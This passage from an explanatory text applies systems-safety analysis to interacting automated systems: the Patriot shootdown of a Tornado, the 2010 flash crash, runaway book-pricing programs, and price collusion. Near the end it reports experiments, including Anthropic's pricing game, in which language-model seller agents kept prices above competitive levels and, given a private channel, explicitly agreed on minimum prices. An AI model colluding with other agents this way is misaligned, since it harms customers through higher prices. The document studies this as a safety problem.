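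Unlike the collision at Überlingen, this accident probably involved a broken part. An engineer listing the ways a Tornado's components could fail would have included an IFF system without power and noted that the aircraft could no longer identify itself. How much that matters depends on what a Patriot battery does when it gets no reply, which an analysis of the Tornado alone would not cover. Similarly, the steep dive followed the approach procedures for the base and became dangerous only in combination with Patriot's criteria. The dive and the launch were therefore an unsafe combination, like the orders at Überlingen.

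### Findings and theories about Patriot

The Defense Science Board, which looked at Patriot as a whole, found that its largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, which never came, and that its operators had learned to trust the software. Mode 4 had performed poorly in many training exercises, and nobody had properly fixed it. Patriot also had little contact with other systems, such as the radar planes tracking friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. The US Army's own board of inquiry concluded that the crews' training fell well short of what such a lethal weapon required.

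Hawley, who worked at the Army Research Laboratory, traced the same problems back to before the war. Tests had shown that Patriot's computers sometimes misclassified objects. Software upgrades did not fully solve the problem, and the operators' training did not cover it. Over 25 years, the crew's job had changed from operating a weapon to supervising an automatic one, but they still trained mostly by repeating set drills. Hawley's team read the inquiry reports and interviewed people who knew the system, so this account is well informed, but it is an interpretation of how the Army reached that point, not an inquiry's finding about either shootdown.

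Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, traces the problem back further, to how the military buys software. If operators first see a system in the final tests, it is too late to change the basic design. In Ding's example from the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery's software lost precision the longer it ran, so the battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Specialists had already written a correction but did not treat it as urgent, because they thought operators were unlikely to leave the computer running for so long.

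Other explanations are more speculative. Theodore Postol, a weapons expert at MIT, suggested to MIT Technology Review that batteries standing close together had picked up each other's radar signals, creating false targets that the computers then matched to real aircraft. John Pike, director of the think tank Globalsecurity.org, added that the Army had never trained with so many batteries so close together. Postol also suspected the interceptors' homing devices, because the interceptors had changed course sharply to reach the aircraft. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, blamed the software in general. Radar interference between batteries would be a clear example of an unplanned channel, a path by which one system unintentionally affects another. However, the RAF's Board did not list it as a factor, and the Tornado's dive and missing reply are enough to explain the classification.

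### McCarthy's analysis of the Tornado

McCarthy analysed the loss of the Tornado with CAST, STPA's counterpart for past accidents. The first hazard in the analysis is a friendly aircraft within range of a missile battery. The coalition could not eliminate that hazard because it needed both aircraft and batteries in Kuwait, so safety depended on coordinating the two.

In the control structure, a joint headquarters in Qatar commanded the whole war. Below it, an air command in Saudi Arabia was responsible for the Tornado and for coordinating the airspace, while a land command in Kuwait was responsible for the Patriot battery. The air command approved approach speeds and heights for Ali Al Salem that took no account of where the batteries were. The land command did not warn its batteries that friendly aircraft would be close by. Each command had liaison staff at the other, but McCarthy could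 not determine from the official reports why this arrangement failed.

McCarthy then asks what the people at each level believed. Their beliefs fit together badly:

| Who | Belief | Actual situation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tornado's crew | Their IFF system was answering | It probably had no power, and the cockpit showed no warning |
| RAF air wing | The check before takeoff was enough, since the cockpit would show any later fault | The cockpit did not show every kind of fault |
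| Patriot battery's crew | Mode 4 was enough to identify friendly aircraft | A friendly aircraft with a fault in Mode 4 looked the same as one that was not friendly |
| Patriot battalion headquarters | Perhaps that a battery on its own could still recognise friendly aircraft by IFF | The battery had only one working way to do so |

The last belief is McCarthy's guess, but the others explain why nobody thought the situation was dangerous. The Tornado's crew did not know that their IFF system had failed, so they had no reason to follow the procedure for a failure. Because the battery's crew thought they were looking at a missile, they had no reason to suspect a faulty aircraft.

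McCarthy also noticed several gaps in the checks. A British air-defence unit at the base, equipped with Rapier missiles, regularly tested the IFF systems of departing aircraft, but it neither reported the Tornado nor logged a fault. The unit's own equipment may have been faulty, or the unit may have never queried the Tornado or overlooked the missing reply. Air traffic controllers usually query aircraft that enter their airspace, yet neither official report mentions anyone querying the Tornado. Even a complete check on the ground could miss a wrong set of codes, because the ground crew would probably test the system with the same codes they had just loaded.

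Some of McCarthy's recommendations repeat those of the RAF, such as a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. McCarthy goes further in recommending that every new controller who takes over an aircraft test its IFF system, and that the Army reconsider letting a battery operate alone where friendly aircraft greatly outnumber threats. Battalion headquarters could also have read out narrower missile criteria over the radio for the crew to enter by hand. McCarthy relied on the published investigations and had no new evidence, so the analysis can't settle what happened. But McCarthy raises good questions that those investigations left open, above all why nobody noticed during an entire mission that the aircraft's IFF was silent.

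### STPA-Coordination and CAST-Coordination

Only the seventh of the nine steps in McCarthy's CAST analysis deals specifically with coordination. Johnson, in *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination* (2017), another thesis supervised by Leveson, argues that existing methods give analysts too little guidance on it. When decision units (people, teams or machines that make decisions) depend on each other, safety depends partly on how well they coordinate. The Tornado's crew and the Patriot battery depended on each other in this way. The crew could dive safely towards the base only if the battery held its fire, and the battery could fire safely only if its target was not a friendly aircraft.

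Johnson's STPA-Coordination and CAST-Coordination add steps for analyzing coordination to STPA and CAST. The analyst looks for four cases of flawed coordination and examines nine elements of coordination.

The elements include authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues used them to study a Norwegian course on operating several drones at once (*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, 2026). The problems they found help explain what each element means, and each problem has a counterpart in the loss of the Tornado.

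| Element | Problem on the drone course | Counterpart in the loss of the Tornado |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | Operators sometimes could not tell whether a command came from a superior or an equal | The air command coordinated the airspace but did not directly control the battery |
| Communication | Operators received so many alerts that they missed some | The battery had no data link, and its voice relay was too slow for a decision that had to be made within a minute |
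| Predictability | Operators were unsure which sensors a drone would favour and how long it would keep to a task | Nobody had told the battery's crew to expect friendly aircraft close by |
| Common understanding | The drones' behaviour did not always match what the operators intended | The Tornado's crew thought they were identifying themselves, and the battery's crew thought they were under attack |

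Communication is only one element of coordination, and *Integrating STPA-Coordination Into SysML Using RAAML* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) stresses that the two are not the same. The liaison staff gave the air and land commands a way to communicate, but the approach to the base still did not account for the batteries. Conversely, good coordination can make some messages unnecessary. The Defense Science Board and McCarthy both suggested safe corridors, which are routes that the two commands agree on in advance. A battery crew that knows friendly aircraft return along a certain route has a reason to doubt an alarm there, even when the aircraft is silent and the radio is down.

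The additional analysis takes time. Using software for designing complex systems, Pennington and colleagues needed 54 hours to model one case, in which an uncrewed aircraft accompanies a crewed one.

Johnson tested CAST-Coordination on one of the Patriot shootdowns and STPA-Coordination on unmanned aircraft. In the Patriot case, Johnson compared the results with the official investigations and concluded that CAST-Coordination was better at identifying influences on the accident and at producing recommendations about coordination. However, Johnson invented the method, and investigators had already examined the accident's causes in detail. The comparison also does not show how much of the benefit comes from the extension to CAST. McCarthy had used ordinary CAST four years earlier and had already traced the loss of the Tornado to poor coordination between the air and land commands. A better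 test would compare CAST-Coordination with ordinary CAST on the same accident, with different analysts using each method.

### What a missing signal means

The people and systems involved all treated the absence of a signal as information, but it meant something different in each place. The Tornado's crew saw no warning in the cockpit, so they believed their IFF system was working. The Rapier unit logged no fault, which could mean either that the aircraft had passed the IFF test or that nobody had carried it out. Patriot's computer received no reply, which it counted as evidence of a missile.

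Patriot's interpretation was reasonable as long as friendly aircraft had working IFF systems, and the Tornado's approach was safe as long as the batteries below could recognise it. Nobody had the job of checking both assumptions together. The Rapier unit's test came closest to doing so, but the Tornado flew to Iraq and back without anyone confirming that it had answered. After the accident, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft be required to give a correct reply after takeoff. Under that rule, a missing reply counts as a fault, and somebody discovers it before the aircraft comes within range of a battery on its way home.

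Separately designed AI agents could misinterpret a missing reply in the same way. Suppose a shop's refund agent asks a bank's agent whether it has already reversed a charge, and pays the customer if no answer comes within an hour. The bank's agent ignores messages from senders it doesn't recognise. Each rule is defensible, but if the bank has already reversed the charge, the customer is paid twice. The shop could avoid this by treating a missing reply as "unknown" and holding the payment until a person has checked with the bank. The customer would have to wait, but a late refund is usually easier to fix than a double one.

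The Patriot crew could not wait, because a real anti-radiation missile would have hit them. When a decision is that urgent, people have to check the assumption beforehand, for example by sending regular test messages and making someone responsible for acting if a reply fails to arrive. The headquarters in Qatar could have assigned that duty, because it had authority over both the Tornado and the battery. The F/A-18 and the unit that shot it down even belonged to the same country's armed forces. The shop and the bank have no common superior, so they would have to agree on who sends the test messages and what each agent does when no answer comes.

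## The flash crash of 2010: trading programs linked by a market

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the main American share indices, already down more than 4% on the day, fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. This event became known as the flash crash. Unlike the Tornado and the Patriot battery, the trading programs involved had no equipment for exchanging signals with each other. Each placed orders on an exchange and read the resulting prices and volumes.

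Two US regulators investigated the crash together: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises the stock markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which supervises futures. Their staffs published a joint report that September, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) carries an edited version of its summary. The staffs traced the crash to the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Investors use it to bet on the whole stock market or to protect themselves against a fall.

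One E-mini was worth about $50,000 at the time, according to Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues in *The Flash Crash*. It trades only on the electronic platform of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which matches buy orders with sell orders. Unmatched orders wait in the order book. Traders can see how many contracts are waiting at each price near the current one, but not who placed the orders.

### What happened between 2:32 and 3:00

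Investors were already nervous about the European debt crisis. By 2:30 p.m. New York time, the buy orders in the E-mini's order book had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection for shares it owned. The regulators' staffs did not name the company. According to a New York Times article excerpted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010), it was Waddell & Reed, which chose the settings for a program supplied by Barclays Capital.

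With those settings, the program aimed to sell 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". It sold 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of at least this size, the company had combined manual orders with programs that also considered price and time, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell rapidly and avoid holding much, probably bought the first contracts. They accumulated about 3,300, then sold about 2,000 from 2:41 through 2:44, while the price fell about 3%. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, bought the cheap E-minis and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

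With too few other buyers, the high-frequency traders began passing contracts back and forth among themselves. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7%. By then, only about $58 million of buy orders remained, less than 1% of the morning's level.

At 2:45:28, the CME's computers paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to climb. Duffy (2010), testifying for the CME before the US Senate's banking committee, said it rose more than 40 points, to 1097, in three minutes.

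Many individual shares had not yet reached their lowest prices. Market makers, the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell, used programs that stopped after a sharp price move so that staff could check what was happening. Some firms then offered worse prices, and a significant number withdrew completely. Sell orders kept arriving, many of them from small investors who had left instructions to sell if a share fell below a certain price. Sometimes the only remaining offers were stub quotes, absurd prices that market makers post only because they have to quote something. *The Flash Crash* by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), a different paper with the same main title, gives the example of Accenture, a consulting company whose shares traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50.

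By about 3:00 most prices were back to normal. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities had taken place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. The exchanges and FINRA, the industry's own regulator, agreed to cancel those trades.

### How selling raised volume and volume raised selling

The joint report describes a feedback loop between the seller's program and the high-frequency traders:

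1. The seller's program sells contracts to high-frequency traders.
2. They soon resell the contracts, often to each other, and each resale adds to the market's volume.
3. The seller's program measures the higher volume and sells faster.
4. The high-frequency traders receive more contracts than before and resell those too.

The program's rule uses volume to measure how much the market can absorb. This usually makes sense, because a busy market tends to have many buyers. But a contract that changes hands ten times adds ten to the volume, even though only one buyer keeps it.

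A small model shows how much this matters. Suppose other investors trade 1,000 contracts a minute whatever the seller does, and the seller's program sells 9% of the previous minute's volume. Each contract it sells changes hands m times within the minute, counting the program's own sale, before it reaches someone who keeps it. The volume V in minute t is then:

V(t) = 1,000 + m × 0.09 × V(t − 1)

The volume before the sale begins is 1,000, so the program always starts by selling 90 contracts. The table shows how many it sells in later minutes.

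| Minute | Each contract trades once (m = 1) | Ten times (m = 10) | Fifteen times (m = 15) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 2 | 98 | 171 | 212 |
| 3 | 99 | 244 | 376 |
| 5 | 99 | 369 | 896 |
| 10 | 99 | 586 | 4,913 |

Each contract sold adds m to the volume and therefore 0.09m to the next minute's sales. If 0.09m is below 1, sales eventually level off. When m is 10, for example, they level off at 900 a minute. If contracts change hands 12 times or more, 0.09m is above 1 and sales keep growing until the seller runs out. The seller's rule is the same in every column, so a developer who tested it only against buyers who keep their contracts would get the results in the first column and find nothing wrong.

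In the real market, the number of resales varied and lower prices attracted some new buyers, but the program did speed up. It sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes to 2:45, or 2,700 a minute, and the remaining 40,000 by about 2:51, or more than 6,000 a minute. Prices were rising during those last six minutes, so fast selling was not enough to push the price down once buyers had returned.

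### The dispute over the cause

The regulators' staffs blamed the large sale, its timing in an already strained market, and how the other programs responded. Fortune (2016) reports that this conclusion drew wide criticism and that the CME contested it.

Kirilenko and colleagues used the trading records of more than 15,000 accounts for 3 to 6 May. They classified the 16 most active intermediaries as high-frequency traders and compared changes in their holdings with changes in the price, second by second. The relationship was not significantly different while the price was falling, and the group behaved on 6 May much as it had on the three days before. Its combined holdings stayed below about 4,000 contracts on all four days. In the minutes before the pause, investors who wanted to sell and stay out were selling about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers were buying, far more than the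 high-frequency traders had ever absorbed.

In an earlier version, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but that their responses made it worse. The two findings are compatible, because traders who sell as usual into a falling market can deepen the fall. The study does not independently confirm the official account, because the researchers had all worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors and the regulators' staffs based part of that account on an early draft.

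Nanex, a market data company, argued that the seller's program never submitted orders that would execute immediately. If so, the program was waiting for buyers to accept its prices, which would make it a less likely cause of the crash. But Menkveld and Yueshen, who obtained data from Waddell & Reed, found that half of the seller's orders were market orders, which execute at the best price available. In another paper, *The Flash Crash*, they argue that the crash happened because arbitrage between the E-mini and the stock market broke down, so the seller had to rely on buyers in only one market.

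In 2015, US authorities named another suspect, Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from a bedroom in London. Sarao was spoofing, which means creating a false impression of supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes a program that kept four to six very large sell orders in the book and moved them whenever the price moved, so that hardly any would execute. On 6 May these orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up 20 to 29% of the sell side of the book. Sarao admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders that day, and pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. He was sentenced to a year of home detention, partly because he had helped prosecutors with other cases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’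 gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

The admission does not show that Sarao caused the crash. The spoofing program's orders were gone by 2:40, before the steepest part of the fall. Aldrich and colleagues examined the whole order book millisecond by millisecond and found little or no relationship between orders that far from the current price and later price movements. They consider it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders caused the crash, and find the official explanation consistent with the data. They cannot rule out that some programs reacted to those distant orders, because outside researchers have no access to the programs' specifications.

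The official account therefore has the best support, though nobody can check it by rerunning the afternoon without the large sale. Aldrich and colleagues add that in such a complex market, any of millions of actions might have set off the fall. An analyst working before the event would have had more use for knowing how the programs would respond to any large sale than for knowing which seller would come first.

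### Drawing the market as the controlled process

The loss in this case is the money investors lose by trading at prices far from what their shares are worth. The hazard is that sell orders reach the market faster than buyers who intend to keep the contracts or shares can fill them.

The trading programs of different firms are connected through the market, so the control structure shows the connection only if the analyst includes the market at the bottom, as the process that all the programs control. Each program's orders change the prices, the volume and the order book, which the other programs receive as feedback. The E-mini and the stock market are two such processes, and the arbitrageurs control both. If the analyst draws only who commands whom, the structure has the two regulators at the top, followed by the exchanges, the trading firms and each firm's program. No arrow then connects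 one firm's program to another's, and the analyst might examine each branch separately and find no problem.

| Controller | Feedback | Control action | Effect on the others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seller's program | Volume in the previous minute | Sells 9% of that volume | High-frequency traders receive more contracts than they want to hold |
| High-frequency traders' programs | Prices and their own holdings | Resell the contracts quickly | The volume measured by the seller's program rises |
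| Arbitrageurs | The gap between E-mini and share prices | Buy E-minis and sell shares | Share prices fall |
| Market makers' programs | Sudden falls in share prices | Stop trading | Sell orders find few buyers |

Grouping the programs by the rule they follow also keeps the analysis manageable, since the actions of 15,000 accounts have far too many combinations to check. With the market in the diagram, the analyst can ask what data each kind of program reads and which other programs can change that data. The analyst can ask the same questions about shops' pricing programs that follow each other's prices, and about AI agents that flood a shared job queue.

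For the feedback loop, the analysis might read:

| Part of the analysis | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Unsafe combination | The seller's program sells faster as volume rises, and high-frequency traders resell contracts to each other, when few other buyers remain |
| Loss scenario | Resales raise the volume. The seller's program responds as if demand had risen and sells faster, which leads to more resales |
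| Constraint on the seller | A program that follows volume must slow down or stop when the price falls sharply or few buy orders remain |
| Constraint on the exchange | The exchange must pause trading when the waiting orders cannot keep the price from jumping |
| Constraint on the regulators | The regulators must coordinate pauses across markets that affect each other |

The seller could have met its own constraint, because prices and waiting orders were public, but its program's settings did not take them into account. But no trader could see how much of the volume came from resales between the same few firms, because the exchange concealed who was trading.

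The market makers' automatic stops form another unsafe combination. A program that stops trading after a sudden fall protects its owner from bad data and large losses, and it would pass any sensible review of the firm. But when many firms stopped at once, small investors' shares sold for pennies. The regulators' staffs also concluded that many simultaneous withdrawals can leave a market without buyers, even though one firm's withdrawal may do little harm.

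### What only the exchange and the regulators could do

Waddell & Reed could have chosen safer settings, but it had no authority over anyone else's program. The CME did not control the programs either, but every E-mini order had to pass through its computers. Its Stop Logic pauses trading for five seconds when a chain of automatic orders would move the E-mini's price by more than six index points. During the pause, traders can enter, change or cancel orders, but none are executed. An auction then sets the price at which trading resumes.

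The CME can do this without knowing how any program works or which one started the trouble. A pause works whatever the programs do, because the exchange stops matching their orders, whereas the rule adopted after Überlingen depends on every crew following it. The payment service in the refund example can similarly stop the shop's refunds, but not the charge reversals made by the bank's agent, which go through another system.

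How much the five-second pause helped is less certain. The regulators' staffs credited it with relieving the selling and bringing back buyers. It can hardly have slowed the seller's program, which measured volume over a full minute and sold more than half of its contracts after the pause. Any benefit must therefore have come mainly from other traders. According to FIA, the futures industry's association, CFTC staff found that the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but the order book stayed much thinner than before.

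Aldrich and colleagues suggest another reason for the recovery. Reports of trades in a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 had been arriving later and later. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were marked as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have withdrawn because the data confused them and returned once they could tell which prices were old. Aldrich and colleagues call this idea preliminary, and the regulators' staffs did not think data delays were the main cause.

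The pause also applied only to the E-mini, and the worst prices in individual shares came after it. Circuit breakers for the whole stock market already existed, but the fall was too small to trigger them. In June 2010 the SEC approved a trial of pauses for individual shares in the S&P 500. If a share's price moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes across all US markets. Coordinating the pause needed a regulator because several exchanges trade the same shares, and a pause on one can leave the others trading. In September the SEC extended the trial to about a thousand large companies and some funds.

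The SEC also approved clearer rules on which trades the exchanges would cancel. Firms had told investigators they were less willing to trade when they could not predict cancellations. For example, a firm that buys from one customer and sells to another is left with an unwanted position if an exchange cancels only one of the trades. The Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform law of 2010, made spoofing illegal.

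Exchanges now have more automatic safeguards. According to CME Group's *Understanding Price Limits and Circuit Breakers*, overnight trading in its US share-index futures pauses for two minutes if the price moves more than 3.5% within an hour, and the overnight price cannot move more than 7% in either direction. During the day, the futures follow the circuit breakers for the whole stock market. CME Group's *Velocity Logic* describes another short pause during which customers can still enter and change orders.

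The evidence on how well such measures work is limited. FX Markets' *Fat-finger error halts yen trading on CME* reports a five-second pause in yen futures after someone entered an order by mistake, so the mechanism operates in practice. On 9 August 2011, the CME handled a record number of messages in similarly tense conditions. Aldrich and colleagues found that the E-mini's price followed much the same course that day as on the afternoon of the flash crash, but without the sudden plunge. Neither case shows what would have happened without the new rules. In a study published by the CFA Institute, Madhavan expected the reforms to help but not to rule out another crash with a different trigger.

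Sudden crashes and spikes have since occurred in other markets, including US government bonds in October 2014 and the British pound in October 2016. This kind of safeguard is harder to apply to the pound than to the E-mini. Banks and other traders exchange pounds on many platforms and directly with each other, so no single operator can pause all trading.

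## Pricing programs that react to one another

In the spring of 2011, two booksellers' programs pushed a price up, rather than down, as trading programs had in the flash crash. A researcher in the lab of Michael Eisen, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print book on developmental biology. Amazon listed fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91.

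*Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* describes how Eisen worked out both sellers' rules by checking the page over the following days. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other seller, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook's program raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's soon followed, falling to $134.97.

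Each rule made some business sense. Profnath probably had a copy and wanted to slightly undercut other sellers. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and was relying on its many good reviews to attract buyers. It would then have to buy a copy elsewhere to fill an order, so it would need a markup.

### Why the price kept rising

Each round multiplies the price by both factors, and 0.9983 × 1.270589 is about 1.2684. After n rounds, a price that started at P(0) has become:

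P(n) = P(0) × 1.2684^n

The price therefore rises by about 27% a round and doubles in ln 2 / ln 1.2684 = 2.9 rounds, or just under three days. Starting from $100, it passes $23 million after 52 rounds, or less than two months.

Neither rule does this against a fixed price. The table shows what happens to each when it meets different rivals.

| | Rival keeps its price at $100 | Rival charges 0.9983 times the other's price | Rival charges 1.270589 times the other's price |
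| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profnath's rule | Stays at $99.83 | Price halves in about 204 rounds | Price doubles in 2.9 rounds |
| Bordeebook's rule | Stays at $127.06 | Price doubles in 2.9 rounds | Price doubles in 1.4 rounds |

The price grows without limit if the product of the two factors is more than 1, and shrinks towards zero if it is less than 1. A seller who knows only its own factor can't tell which will happen. If bordeebook had tested its program on a list of ordinary prices, it would have found a reasonable 27% markup every time.

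Unlike the airlines at Überlingen, either seller could have solved the problem alone. If profnath had set a maximum of $200, bordeebook's price would have stopped at $254. Many commercial pricing programs offer such limits, as Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) note in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. The harm was also slight, because anyone who wanted the book could buy a used copy. But a limit that stops a $23 million price does not stop programs from settling on a price that is a fifth too high but looks normal.

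### How sellers can keep prices high without an agreement

Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, simulates a market in which four sellers offer similar products that each cost 1 to make. All four choose their prices at the same time each round. At the competitive price of 1.33, no seller can gain by changing only its own price, and each earns 0.08 a round. A monopolist who owned all four firms would charge 2.05 and earn 0.20 a round from each.

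Suppose all four sellers charge 2.05 and one cuts its price to 1.50. It takes customers from the others and earns 0.34 that round, a gain of 0.14. If the others retaliate and everybody ends up at the competitive price, the seller then earns 0.12 less per round than before the cut. After two such rounds, it has lost more than it gained. A seller that expects retaliation may therefore never cut its price. Economists call this tacit collusion, meaning that sellers keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to do so.

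Pricing programs could make tacit collusion easier because they can detect and match a price cut within minutes, which leaves the seller that made the cut little time to profit from it. The best evidence that this happens in a real market comes from German petrol stations, which Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The stations have to report every price change to a public database, and software that learns from past prices and sales became widely available to them in 2017.

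No public record showed which stations used the software, so the researchers inferred it from sudden changes in four measures of a station's pricing: how often it changed its price each day, how fast it responded to rivals, and how strongly it reacted to the price of crude oil and to the local weather. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), a summary of the study by two of the researchers, describes the method. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of the measures changed within four weeks. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

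Stations that buy such software may differ in other ways, such as having better managers. To account for this, the researchers estimated the software's effect using decisions at brand headquarters, which should not depend on conditions at any one station. They could not observe those decisions either, so they used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted the software as a proxy.

Adoption raised a station's margin by about 15% on average, but margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and were then almost 40% higher than in areas where none had. An earlier version of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), found that margins started to rise only about a year after every station in an area had adopted, which would fit programs that take time to learn. Stations in these areas also became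 more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut by cutting their own price, but no more likely to follow a price increase.

The study measured margins, which are what remains after the wholesale cost. This helps answer the objection that petrol stations have similar costs, so their prices would move together even under fierce competition. If the software had raised margins by tracking wholesale prices or predicting demand better, it should also have raised them at stations without competitors.

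The study has two weaknesses that are harder to answer. Some stations may have changed their habits for reasons other than new software. Also, nobody outside the industry knows whether neighbouring stations bought the same program or different ones. If they bought the same one, the programs were not separately designed, and the supplier could be passing information between competitors. The researchers know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any petrol brand or software company.

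### Language models as sellers

Older pricing programs need long training before they keep prices high. Fish and colleagues found that language models do so quickly and without special training. The researchers had two copies of GPT-4 compete for 300 rounds. Each agent saw both sellers' prices and its own sales, and could leave itself notes for the next round. Each agent's instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation, retaliation or price wars. The agents could communicate only through their prices, yet they consistently settled on prices above the competitive level.

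Agents charged less when their instructions included a sentence saying that a lower price usually sells more units, even though agents without that sentence could also state this when asked. Fish and colleagues restarted some runs from an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with a single sentence about avoiding price wars, and the agent set substantially higher prices. Sentences about undercutting the competitor had the opposite effect. Concern about price wars is therefore at least part of the cause of the higher prices.

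Newer models behave similarly. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92 for two sellers.

These agents were copies of one model. Lee tested separately trained models, using the cheapest versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek in the four-seller market described above. Each combination of models played 20 games of 200 rounds. In the table, sellers' extra profit is 0% at the competitive price and 100% at the monopoly price, while customers' benefit from competition falls from 100% to 0% between those prices.

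| Sellers | Average price | Sellers' extra profit | Customers' benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 21% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | −19% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 76% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% | −11% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% | −1% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% | 32% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% | 94% |

Three of these markets were worse for customers than a monopoly, though the one with Gemini and Claude was only slightly worse. When all four sellers were GPT, prices usually drifted far above the monopoly price and never settled. In four of the 20 games with only Gemini, all the sellers opened at 3.00 and stayed there, earning less than half of what they would have earned under competition. The sellers described this in their notes as a stable, cooperative outcome. An analyst who looked only for unusually high profits would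 have missed both problems.

Results from single-model markets also did not predict prices in mixed markets. Gemini and Claude together kept prices closer to the monopoly level than either did alone, while prices in the market with all four models were close to the competitive level. Most of the differences between mixed and single-model markets could be due to chance once Lee corrects for the number of comparisons, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single result.

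Prices also depend on what the agents see and how they set prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using language models to sell identical goods. Agents that saw the full price history and chose a new price every round could keep prices high. Other agents saw only a summary and, every 25 rounds, chose a set of probabilities from which a program drew the prices. When these agents played each other, their prices moved towards the competitive price. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor who examines only the model and its instructions will miss part of what determines the prices. They avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning.

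### Anthropic's pricing game

Agents that can message each other don't have to coordinate through prices alone. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight agents. Each tried to maximise its own profit, and all paid the same wholesale price. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. In the first round, one wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to divide up the market. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

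Anthropic then removed every direct channel. The agents could still see each other's prices on a public listings board, and they matched them to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but the objection about shared costs is much stronger here than in the petrol study. Sellers with the same costs and similar goods would also arrive at the same price if they competed hard. Anthropic does not report how far the price was above cost, which is the figure that matters. The experiments by Fish and colleagues and by Lee are better evidence of tacit collusion because they compare prices with a known competitive level. Anthropic's game is most informative about the private channel, since competing agents have no reason to agree on minimum prices.

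### Would this happen in a real market?

Real sellers differ from one another more than the agents in most experiments do. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. Two agents told to consider long-term profit charged 22% more than the competitive price. The increase fell to 10% when one of them considered only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its competitor's past prices. With five agents that all considered long-term profit, it was 3%.

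This is a good reason not to expect the highest laboratory prices everywhere, but prices can still stay above the competitive level. Three agents charged more than two did, at 36% above the competitive price. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one still produced prices 21% above it, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Lee's market with Gemini and Claude also shows that different developers' models can keep prices high together. Many markets also have few sellers. A driver may have only two or three petrol stations nearby, and Assad and colleagues found the largest effect in markets of that size.

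None of the experiments had real customers, changing products or new competitors. The petrol study did, but it covers an older kind of software. Together, the experiments and the petrol study make it plausible that language-model sellers will sometimes raise prices in real markets, but they don't show how often or by how much.

### Whose losses count

An ordinary STPA might miss this problem. If a petrol company did the analysis, its list of losses would probably include selling below cost and losing customers to competitors. It would not include a 40% higher margin, because the company would count that as a success.

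Such an analysis could even make matters worse. A price war costs sellers money, so the analyst would count it as a hazard and write a constraint to prevent it. Fish and colleagues gave their agents almost exactly that constraint when they added the sentence about avoiding price wars, and prices went up. The table compares this analysis with one that includes customers' losses.

| Part of the analysis | Only the sellers' losses count | The customers' losses count too |
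| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss | A seller loses profit | Customers pay more than they would if the sellers competed |
| Hazard | Prices fall towards cost | Prices stay well above the competitive level |
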